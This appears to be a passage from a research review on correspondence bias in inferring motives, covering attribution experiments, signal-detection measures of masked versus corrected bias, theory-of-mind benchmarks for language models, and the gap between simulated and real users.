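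Walker and colleagues argue that psychologists got this standard wrong for the Castro essays. Jones and Harris assumed that an assignment fully explains what a student writes. But when Sherman asked university students in 1980 to write in favor of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. If some opponents refuse, supporters will be overrepresented among the students who write the essay, and a reader should take that into account.

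Suppose half of all students support Castro and every supporter would write a pro-Castro essay when told to. The probability that a student who wrote an assigned pro-Castro essay supports him then depends on how many opponents would also write one.

| Opponents who would comply | Probability that the writer supports Castro |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 85% | 54% |
| 67% | 60% |
| 50% | 67% |

Opinions and pressure also come in degrees, so Walker and colleagues use the logistic model from the museum example, which adds disposition and pressure together. They give the observer a bell-shaped prior for the visitor's disposition, centered on 0 (an even chance of giving under no pressure) with a standard deviation of 1. The observer's estimate of the disposition rises to 0.39 when the visitor donates under no pressure, to 0.75 when the visitor finds a way to give although the donation jar is missing,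 and to only 0.08 when the visitor donates after the guide has pleaded that the museum may close. The estimate stays at 0 only when the pressure is so strong that everybody would give.

Walker and colleagues applied this model to published experiments instead of running new ones. It reproduces the partial allowance that readers made for the assignment in the Castro experiments, as well as two findings that are harder to explain as neglect of the situation. In a 1971 experiment by Jones and colleagues, readers who saw a weak essay in favor of legalizing marijuana, and knew that the side was assigned, concluded that the writer was probably against it. In the model, an assignment should produce a fairly strong essay even from a neutral writer, so a weak one suggests reluctance. In a 1982 experiment by Quattrone, readers knew the writer's opinion and had to estimate the pressure from the experimenter.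 They inferred some pressure even when the writer's opinion already explained the essay, which people who always underrate situations should not do.

A related study by Walker and Vul in 2021 measured the strength of the situation separately from judgments of skill. One group estimated how many people could toss a coin into various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. Another group judged a player's skill from a single hit or miss. The second group's judgments fitted what the model predicted from the first group's estimates. Those estimates might be wrong, since nobody tested how many people of average skill would succeed.

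The main difficulty is that almost any inference can be made to look rational by assuming the observer believes that situations are weak. Walker and colleagues concede that adding such a belief to the model would only rename the bias, and cite Quattrone's result as evidence that they have not done so. Their assumptions about the Castro essays are still generous. They call the assignment strong because 88% of neutral students would comply, but they also assume that opinions vary so widely that only about half of opposed students would. If everyone were simply for or against Castro, as in the table, 85% compliance among opponents would justify a gap of only 8 percentage points between assigned pro-Castro and anti-Castro essays. Walker and colleagues did not fit the model's numbers to the data, so they show that sound reasoning would leave some gap, but not one as large as Jones and Harris found.

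Morris and Larrick tried to get around this in 1995 by asking readers what they believed about compliance. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with those beliefs. Again, this doesn't show that the conclusions were accurate, because a reader who overestimates how many students refuse will reason correctly to a wrong answer. Walker and colleagues' model also leaves out the quiz experiment, which did have a real standard for group averages. They say the model would need to handle several people's behavior at once to cover it.

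### Adding a known cause

Each of these tests could measure error if its designers planted a known cause first. For the ambiguous failures, they could take a program that times out, slow down the server in half of the runs, and put an inefficient loop in the agent's code in the other half. If the record contains no clue about which they did, the right answer is 50% for each cause, whoever is asking. If it includes a server log, the right answer depends on what the log shows. The designers could then remove the planted cause and run the agent again to check that it succeeds. The FinQA and Spider labels lack this check, so a failure counts as external even if the agent would also have reasoned badly with all the evidence.

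For the test of names, a program could simulate students by choosing each one's ability, the difficulty of the exam, and the names independently at random. Names would then carry no information about obstacles. If the prompt explained this, a model that changed its explanation with the name would be making an error, and real differences between groups could not justify the change.

The Castro experiment could work the same way. A designer gives each simulated writer an opinion, has a third of the opponents refuse the assignment, and tells the system under test the refusal rate. An assigned pro-Castro essay should raise the probability that its writer supports Castro from 50% to 60%. A system that stays at 50% has ignored evidence, and one that answers 75% has shown correspondence bias. In a second set of essays nobody refuses, so the answer should be 50%. A harder version would withhold the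 refusal rate and instead show the system how earlier writers with known opinions responded to the assignment.

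## Telling a corrected bias from a masked one

A designer who plants a known cause can count a system's errors, but the count can fall whether the bias has been corrected or only masked. The bias is corrected if the system has become better at identifying which actions a constraint really explains. It is masked if the system has started to attribute actions to the situation more often, whether or not a constraint was present. It is also masked if the system's explanations improve but its predictions and decisions don't change.

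### Two hundred actions and one prompt

Suppose a test bed contains 200 actions. The agent was free to do something else in 100 of them, and a constraint left it no choice in the other 100. For each action, the system answers "motive" or "situation". Walker and colleagues' defense of correspondence bias doesn't apply here because it concerns situations that only partly compel people.

At first the system answers "motive" for 90 of the free actions and 70 of the constrained ones, so it is right about 90 free and 30 constrained actions, or 60% of the total. The designer then adds a line to the prompt telling it to consider the situation. It now answers "motive" for 65 free actions and 35 constrained ones, so it is right about 65 of each, or 65%. It misreads half as many constrained actions as before, but its errors on free actions have risen from 10 to 35.

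Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, separates these two effects. It measures sensitivity with a number called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(share of free actions called "motive") − z(share of constrained actions called "motive")

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that has that share of the curve below it, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.90) is 1.28. The system starts with a d' of 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76. After the prompt, d' is practically the same, at 0.385 − (−0.385) = 0.77.

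To see why, suppose the system gives every action a score for how strongly it points to a motive. The scores of the constrained actions form a bell curve around 0, and those of the free actions form an equally wide one around d'. The system answers "motive" whenever a score is above some threshold. When d' is higher, the curves overlap less, so the system can tell the two kinds of action apart more often. Moving the threshold changes the answers but not the curves, so d' stays the same.

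| System | "Motive" on free actions | "Motive" on constrained actions | Accuracy | d' | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | 90 | 70 | 60% | 0.76 | −0.52 |
| After the prompt | 65 | 35 | 65% | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| A better system | 90 | 20 | 85% | 2.12 | 0.84 |

The prompt moved the threshold to the midpoint between the curves, which is the best place for it when both kinds of action are equally common. No other threshold would take this system above 65%. The system in the last row reaches 85% because its curves are almost three times as far apart.

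With 100 actions of each kind, an estimate of d' has a standard error of about 0.2. A test of this size would easily detect the better system but could miss a small but real gain from the prompt. The calculation also assumes bell curves of equal width. Designers can avoid that assumption by asking the system for probabilities instead of one-word answers and comparing its two error rates at every possible threshold.

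### When a moved threshold is enough

The prompt helps where constraints are common, because accuracy rises and fewer constrained agents are blamed for something they could not avoid. The table shows how accuracy depends on the mix of actions.

| Share of actions that are constrained | Before the prompt | After the prompt | Better system | Always giving the more common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
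| 20% | 78% | 65% | 88% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| 80% | 42% | 65% | 82% | 80% |

The prompt helps when more than about 42% of actions are constrained and hurts when fewer are. Whether to use it also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. An employer deciding whom to dismiss may accept excusing more people who could have acted otherwise in order to blame fewer who couldn't.

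When 80% of agents are constrained, a program that always answered "situation" would beat a system prompted to consider the situation, without looking at any of the actions. The gain from prompting also depends on knowing how common constraints are, which the prompt doesn't include. If a designer tells the system that 20% of agents are constrained in one run and 80% in another, a sensible system will adjust its threshold by itself. A system that answers the same way in both runs has only acquired a new fixed tendency, which will be wrong in some settings.

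### Three checks

Matched pairs are the simplest check. The designer gives the system two records that differ only in the constraint and sees whether the answer changes. Gelpí and colleagues did this with the open and closed restaurant. Many pairs together give both rates needed to calculate d'. A system can still pass by reacting to a word such as "closed" or "train", so the set should include constraints that don't bind, such as a closed shop the agent had no plan to visit.

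In the second check, the designer removes the constraint and asks the system to predict what the agent will do. For the party guest who left to catch the last train, this means asking about a night when trains run until morning. A system that correctly attributes the departure to the train should give a 65% chance that the guest stays late, the same as for any other guest, while one that inferred that the guest disliked the party would give 30%. If a system cites the train when asked but still predicts 30%, the correction has changed only its explanation.

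Good predictions are not enough to show that a bias has been corrected, because errors about the reward and the planner can cancel out, as they did in one of the networks that Shah and colleagues trained in 2019.

The third check therefore tests decisions based on the attribution. The host chooses whether to invite the guest again, and the designer measures the regret of that choice. This exposes errors that cancel out in a prediction, because the host acts on the inferred wish without using the guest's planner.

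### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, come close to the second check with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The constraint is hidden from the agent: Mary can't see into the can, so reporting the mold is not in her choice set. Each story has three questions:

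1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mold?
2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mold?
3. She paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get about 50% right. The table shows results for some of the 21 models, including GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper.

| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
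|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always recognized that the character didn't know, then judged the character's behavior as if they knew. A score of 15.3% is too far below 50% to come from guessing. In another story, a neighbor sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control, and gave the same answer when told to think step by step. People did consistently well on all three questions in a sample of 50 stories.

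Gu and colleagues also tried several kinds of help. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, similar to the prompt in the example above, lowered GPT-4o's behavior score from 49.5% to 47.3%. Reminding it of its own answer to the awareness question raised its behavior score to 82.8% and its judgment score to 42.2%. When it got both the reminder and a specific instruction to think about what each person is aware of, it scored above 93% on both.

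*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) used these stories again to test three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B recognized the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behavior only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, and adding a brief round of training before each question raised it to 69.7%. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model, so the exact figures depend on the details of the test, but both studies found a large gap.

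In the follow-up, Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. Llama may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or it may be capable of that reasoning but not use it without a cue. The effect of the reminder favors the second explanation, though they leave the question open. One result looks more like a shift in Llama's answering habits. When they showed it an answered question from a similar story, its behavior score rose to 66.0% but its judgment score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. A model that had learned to apply what the character knew should have improved on both.

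### Why a reminder can look better than it is

In every SimpleToM story, the character is unaware of a key fact, so the right answer to the first question is always "no" and a program that always said "no" would score 100%. Gu and colleagues left out characters who know the facts because a model could get those stories right without considering what the character knows. That is a fair objection to using such stories alone, but without any of them the benchmark provides only one of the two rates needed to calculate d'. It therefore can't distinguish a model that can tell whether characters are aware from one that is biased toward answering "no".

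In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, on 200 SimpleToM stories.

| What Chung and colleagues added to the story | Correct predictions of behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.0% |
| The awareness question, without an answer | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 75.5% |

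About two-thirds of the gain came from the question alone. Even when given the opposite answer, which was usually false, Jev did better than with no help. Chung and colleagues then found that when the supplied answer was "no" in every story, Jev's 200 choices were identical to those it made with its own answers, 18 of which had been wrong. The reminder may have helped Jev to reason about each character, but a fixed "no" would have worked just as well.

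OpenJev-0.6B, a much smaller model, showed the opposite pattern. It answered correctly about awareness in 3.7% of stories and about behavior and judgment in 83.5%. It presumably tended to choose the more ordinary action, which is always correct in these stories.

Adding stories in which Mary has opened the can and seen the mold would fix this. A system that always answered "no" would then fail, as would one that favored ordinary actions. Gu and colleagues already had annotators check what the character in every story would do if they knew, so much of the work is done. Because the added stories lift the constraint, they would also fully provide the second check.

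### How newer models do

No one appears to have published SimpleToM results for the strongest models of late 2026. Chung and colleagues tested two inexpensive models from this year with little or no reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 87.2% on awareness and 31.0% on behavior and judgment combined, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 90.2% and 55.4%. GPT-5's combined score in the earlier study was 52.2%. The gap between awareness and the combined score has persisted across several generations of models, at least when they answer quickly.

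There is some evidence that stronger models can close this gap. *DialToM* (2026) gives a model a description of what a speaker thinks and intends, without the conversation itself, and asks which continuation fits. Most models tested were good at inferring mental states from a conversation but did badly at this reverse task, and several did no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly about 83% of the time. Giving its written reasoning to weaker models raised their scores by as much as 76 percentage points, so their main difficulty was probably working out what follows from a mental state.

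Decisions are harder still. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of agents in a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some rooms, has private information and can send a limited number of messages. The agents have to finish a shared task, such as placing an object on a particular table, and then each answers a question about what another agent knows. Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that the agents could complete when everyone had all the information, so a failure should come from poor coordination rather than trouble with doors or furniture.

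| Model | Standard tasks: completed | Standard tasks: right about beliefs | Hard tasks: completed | Hard tasks: right about beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |

None of the seven models completed any hard task on all three attempts. In one run, an agent wasted two messages asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter. The agent adjusted its plan to this constraint only after the plan had failed, when it gave the job to someone else.

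Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what others know but cannot reliably act on it. The hard tasks are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a program wrote them using examples drawn mostly from earlier failures by models such as GPT-5.4. On the standard tasks, the gap between reporting and acting disappears for GPT-5.4 and reverses for both Gemini models. The task and belief scores also aren't directly comparable, because a task can fail at any of a dozen steps, while a belief question needs only one answer. A fairer test would compare each agent's decisions with those it makes when told what its partner can and cannot do.

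### Right answers from the wrong computation

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) distinguishes between a model that gives the same answers as people and one that reaches them by the same computation. Its example is the mirror test, in which an animal is taken to recognize itself if it sees a red dot on its reflection and touches its own forehead. An engineer could build a robot that passes this test without recognizing itself, by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

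A motive-inference system's computation matters because it determines how the system handles cases the test left out. A system that follows the rule "if something is closed, blame the situation" would pass a large set of matched pairs, then fail on the first agent who had no interest in the closed shop. The computation doesn't have to resemble human thinking, and that of BIPaCK's physics engine surely doesn't.

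One way to look for such rules is to change the setting. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) used two matched settings, one about containers and one about movies. GPT-4o was given a person's actions and part of their mental state, and had to infer the rest. If it used one general account of how minds work, its answers in one setting should have predicted its answers in the other. They did for beliefs, with a correlation of .78, but not for desires, which a motive-inference system is supposed to find.

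Another way is to alter a familiar task so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini this way. They wrote new items in case the models had trained on published ones. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself and then reads the label. Without its reasoning mode, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when asked why.

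Claude got full marks on 10 of the 14 altered items with reasoning turned on and on 4 without it. But every model failed, or nearly failed, the same four items. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Nothing covers the flower, so Adu should see it after coming home. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This is the reverse of correspondence bias, because Claude assumed a constraint, Adu's ignorance, that the scene had removed.

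De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. Greater reliability would still count as correcting a motive-inference system's bias if it held for both free and constrained agents. The four shared failures are weaker evidence than they look, because the models may have inferred Adu's mental state correctly but represented the room incorrectly. Hu and colleagues warn that altered tasks often test general reasoning like this, and that companies can train later models on the altered items, which raises scores without changing how the models work.

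### Debiased words that kept their bias

Researchers studying gender bias in word embeddings faced the same problem earlier. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways end up close together. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far it lies along the line from "she" to "he". They then removed that component from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", bringing their measured bias to zero. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that confined most gender information to a single number, which users could then drop.

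In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested what bias was left. They had a program sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, into two groups by closeness alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict the original gender bias of 4,000 others.

| Test | 2016 method: before | 2016 method: after | 2018 method: before | 2018 method: after |
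|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting into two groups matches gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses gender correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

"Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The distance along the line had been a good sign of bias until people tried to change it. Then it could fall to zero while most of the pattern behind it remained. The share of "motive" answers could fail as a measure in the same way. If developers train a system to give fewer of these answers, the share will fall, and only a different measure will show whether anything else has changed.

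The comparison has a limit. Gonen and Goldberg showed that the gender information was still there and argued that a résumé-screening program could pick it up, but they did not build one to test this. A motive-inference system has to keep information about motives, so finding such information inside it would not show bias. The second and third checks directly test what matters, which is whether the system uses that information when a constraint already explains the action.

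### How the earlier systems do on the three checks

Nobody can apply these checks to Starace and Soule's networks, whose data included no constrained agents, or to most of the tests of blame, where the causes are unknown. Li and colleagues knew the causes of the FinQA failures, but showing that training made ReTAS more sensitive would require error rates from before and after training, with failures of the agent counted separately from failures of the evidence.

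The table covers the other main cases. For the second check, a change in the constraint counts whether the designers lifted it or imposed it.

| System | Matched pairs | Prediction when the constraint changes | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPaCK, on AGENT | Passes | Passes | Not tested |
| ToMnet-G, on AGENT | Passes only if trained on the same trial types | Same | Not tested |
| Tan and colleagues' Bayesian model, on BIB | Passes | Passes | Not tested |
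| LAIP with GPT-4o, on the restaurants | Passes | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt, on the restaurants | Fails | Not tested | Not tested |
| Doering and colleagues' network | Not tested | Mostly fails | Not tested |
| Jonnavittula and Losey's robot arm | Not tested | Not tested | Passes |
| Kim and colleagues' maze learner | Not tested | Not tested | Passes |

AGENT and BIB score a system on its predictions of the agent's actions, so their matched pairs cover the first two checks together. Both systems that pass received the constraint directly from the scene data. The two robots pass the third check because their designers measured how well the robots acted on what they had inferred. Neither robot study included demonstrators who behaved the same way by choice rather than because of a constraint.

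Nobody has run all three checks on the same system. The restaurant task would be easy to extend. After the agent has turned back from the closed Japanese restaurant and eaten Chinese food, the designer could open all three restaurants, ask the system where the agent will go next, and then have it book the agent a table. A system that names Japanese food as the agent's favorite but still books the Chinese restaurant has a masked bias.

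## What simulated agents leave out about people

A system could pass all three checks on the restaurant task and still misread real diners, because simulated agents are simpler than people. The restaurant agent has three places to eat, tastes that never change and only one kind of obstacle. Designers can address some of these simplifications by adding detail. Constraints that change what a person wants are harder to handle, because there may then be more than one right answer about the person's motive.

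### A short list of causes, a fixed reward and a known way of erring

In the restaurant task, each restaurant is either open or closed. If a system is told that the Japanese restaurant is open, it has to attribute the agent's turning back to taste or chance. A real diner might turn back because of a long queue, an expired bank card or a former boss inside. Nobody can list every reason in advance, so a system needs to reserve some probability for causes missing from its model. Test beds rarely check whether it does, because the true cause is always one the designers listed.

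The designers also give each agent a reward that stays the same, while people's enjoyment depends on their state. *Confusing Context with Character* (Han, Liu and Loewenstein, 2022) cites a study by Haggag and colleagues in which college students assigned to early-morning classes were later less likely to major in the subject. The students apparently mistook their tiredness for a lack of interest, and an observer who inferred that they disliked the subject would make the same mistake.

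The third simplification is that Chan and colleagues could tell their observer exactly how each simulated agent was irrational, whereas a real person may compare laptops for a week and then grab the nearest sandwich. Suppose a system learns from the laptop choice that the person's β in the Boltzmann rule is 2. If it started with even odds on which of two sandwiches they prefer, seeing them buy one raises its probability that they prefer that sandwich to 88%. If their β for sandwiches is really 0.2, the probability should rise only to 55%.

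### When a constraint changes what a person wants

In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used this story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, in which a person stops wanting something they cannot have because wanting it in vain is unpleasant. Elster argues that this happens unintentionally, unlike a deliberate effort to be content with less. Adaptive preferences also differ from learned ones. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city will probably go on preferring it wherever they live, but an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns.

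Suppose the party guest has had to catch an early train for a year and has come to find parties dull after eleven. When night trains start running, the guest still leaves at eleven. A system that infers a dislike of late parties is right about what the guest wants now, but a system that attributes the departure to the early train is also partly right, because the train produced that dislike.

Test beds that draw the reward and the constraint separately exclude such cases. A designer could include them by letting the constraint change the reward. For example, the reward for staying late, relative to leaving, might start at 1, fall by 0.2 for every month of early trains and rise by 0.2 for every month of night trains. With β at 2, the guest would at first stay late 88% of the time when free to do so. After ten months of early trains the reward is −1, so the guest stays only 12% of the time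 when night trains begin. After ten months of night trains, the guest again stays 88% of the time. The designer would then have to score two answers, one about what the guest wants now and one about what the guest would have wanted without the early trains.

Elster meant to criticize the idea that a society should simply satisfy the wants people have. The same objection applies to a machine acting on someone's behalf. If it serves only the guest's present wishes, it will never suggest the night train, and the guest may not find out that late parties can be fun.

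Some people want a thing more because they can't have it, so a designer can't fix the problem with a general rule that constrained people want less.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about how people behave, so they might seem to solve these problems. The best measurements of how closely they imitate people come from studies of simulated users, which developers use to test and train AI assistants.

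Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, which tests AI customer-service agents for airlines and shops. Each person received a written goal, such as returning an air purifier, and talked to an agent run by GPT-5.2. Three groups of participants covered the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language-model simulators attempt the same tasks with the same agent.

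They summarize the results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, which is the average of six scores. Four compare behavior: communication style, how much information users give and when, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react to errors. Each behavioral score averages several measures of the form

similarity = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with each kind of user on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent.

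| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | HumanLM-opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 30.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 19.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 38.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 50.7 |
| Agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 61.6 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |

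The column for people shows how well the groups of participants agreed with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator. HumanLM-opinion is a small model that its developers trained to imitate people.

Most simulators were too cooperative and too uniform. People wrote messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so a developer who tested it only on simulators would probably overestimate it.

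Simulated users can make an agent's scores too high or too low. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), they made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on the hardest ones, where agents succeeded with real people 30.8% of the time. A developer therefore can't correct for simulated users by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

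Prompting a simulator to act more like a person did not help much either. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

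Like the language models in the dungeon, the people in this study were playing a part, and someone who really wants a refund may behave differently. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to exclude participants who played their role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If GPT-5 tended to reject unusual but genuine behavior, the remaining participants would look more alike than real customers do.

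### Matching the variety of real users

A simulator could match people's averages without matching their variety. If half of all customers are always polite and half never are, a simulator that is polite in every second message has the right average but resembles nobody. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, tested for this with 24 simulators:

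1. They took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had each simulator pursue the same goals.
2. A language model described how each user behaved, for example how they made requests and responded to answers.
3. A program sorted the descriptions into 500 groups of similar behavior.
4. They compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and is larger the more they differ. The first row compares two sets of real users with similar goals.

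| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | .028 | .020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .246 | .466 |
| HumanLM-opinion | .247 | .531 |
| GPT-5.4 | .248 | .479 |
| UserLM-8B | .349 | .411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .608 | .660 |

Even the closest simulators were far from real users, especially on writing. UserLM-8B did best on writing, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations. A mixture of two simulators that behaved differently was closer to real users than either one alone, which suggests that a test bed should not rely on a single model to play every agent.

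HumanLM-opinion was almost tied for first place on coding, although it had done badly at playing a customer. A simulator's realism therefore depends on the task and on what researchers measure. Part of the gap between real and simulated users may also come from the assistants. The real users had talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5. People might have behaved differently with Qwen3.5.

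In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small assistant, changing only the simulated user each copy practiced with. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and the other was the same model after further training on messages from real users. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn.

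The assistant that had practiced with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one that had practiced with the model trained on real messages won 58.1%. Yet the first assistant's average score from automatic judges had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with its own practice partner. Its developers would have had no reason to suspect a problem if they had tested it only with that simulator.

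### What findings about dialogue imply for motive inference

None of these studies tested a motive-inference system, and part of the gap they found would not matter for one. DeepSeek-V3.1 differed most from people in communication style, but a system that tracks someone walking past a restaurant has no data on how politely they write. Without the style score, DeepSeek-V3.1's average would be 82.2 and people's 93.7, so the gap would shrink by about a third. The studies also provide little evidence about gridworld agents, whose behavior comes from a planner.

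The findings are more worrying for tests in which language models play the agents. Zhou and colleagues gave people and simulators the same goals, so the differences lie in how each turns a goal into behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, and a motive-inference system needs the right assumptions about it. In the air purifier task, GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person who answered in fragments and was unsure which order to return took eight. A system trained on simulated customers might mistake the person's short answers for reluctance, when the person lacked the information.

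*What Would GPT Click* (2026) compares real and simulated clicks, which are closer than dialogue to the actions in most test beds. In a first-click test, people see a design and click where they would begin a task. Language models are likely to favor labels whose wording resembles the task, so they predict what the designer intended better than they predict what users do. If simulated agents follow the obvious route from goal to action more often than people do, the agents' goals will be easier to infer, and a system's accuracy on them will probably be higher than its accuracy on people.

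### Paying people to have a known goal

Researchers can give real people a known goal by paying them to pursue it. Vernon Smith (1976) set out the theory behind this method, which economists call induced value, in *Experimental economics*. An experimenter might pay a participant a dollar for each red token they collect and nothing for blue ones. Even a participant with no interest in tokens then has a reason to want red ones.

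The method relies on people preferring more money to less. Let R(x) be the payment for outcome x, and let U be the value a participant places on money. If U always rises with the amount, then

U(R(x)) > U(R(y)) whenever R(x) > R(y)

The experimenter therefore knows how the participant ranks the outcomes, even without knowing U. The experimenter still doesn't know how strong the preference is, because a dollar matters more to some people than to others.

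This makes it possible to build a test bed with real people. Suppose an experimenter pays half the participants for red tokens and half for blue. A separate random draw decides who hears privately that the red drawer is locked. The system under test sees only which token each person takes, so the constraint is hidden from the system without anyone having to lie. The experimenter would calculate the right answers as for the peanut shopper, but would measure the error rate from the real mistakes of participants who were free to choose, instead of setting it.

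A participant may have other goals that remain unknown, such as finishing quickly, pleasing the experimenter or being fair to others. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, notes that every experiment rests on unstated assumptions, such as that the pay is adequate and the instructions are clear. When a result contradicts a theory, one of these assumptions may be wrong rather than the theory.

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott gave people a card that could be exchanged for $2 and asked for the lowest price they would accept for it. Under the usual rules of this procedure, the computer draws a random offer, and a participant whose price is no higher than the offer sells at the offered amount. The best answer is $2, because a higher price can only make the participant miss an offer above $2, and a lower price can only make them sell for less than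 $2. But the stated prices did not match the card's known value, and Cason and Plott attribute the difference to participants who misunderstood the procedure. A system that treated those prices as true valuations would wrongly infer that participants were attached to the card.

An observer can also make the opposite error, dismissing every odd price as a misunderstanding and missing a real feature of how people value things. People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, a pattern called the endowment effect. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports that the effect persists among participants who clearly understood the task.

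An induced goal also differs from most goals people have, because it lasts for perhaps an hour and the participant knows where it came from. We can learn little from it about someone who has lived with a constraint for years and adapted to it.

### Observers who lose money by misjudging others

Han and colleagues used payments to test the observers instead. Participants first decided how much of $2.00 to give to another person. This amount was a real measure of their generosity, and later events could not change it.

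The experimenters then randomly assigned participants to one of two games. In one, cooperating always paid the player more, and in the other, defecting did. Participants saw how people had acted and knew the incentives in both games. Finally, they chose whose gift from the first stage to receive and said how much they would pay to get their choice. Because assignment was random, players of the cooperative game should be no more generous on average than players of the other game.

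Suppose half of the players are generous. Everyone cooperates in the first game, but only generous people do in the second. An observer who allows for the incentives learns nothing from the first game and still gives each player a 50% chance of being generous. In the second, this observer gives cooperators a 100% chance and defectors 0%, which also averages 50%. An observer who ignores which game people played sees that 75% of all players cooperate. Two-thirds of those cooperators are generous, so this observer gives every player of the first game a 67% chance of being generous, but gives players of the second an average of only 33%.

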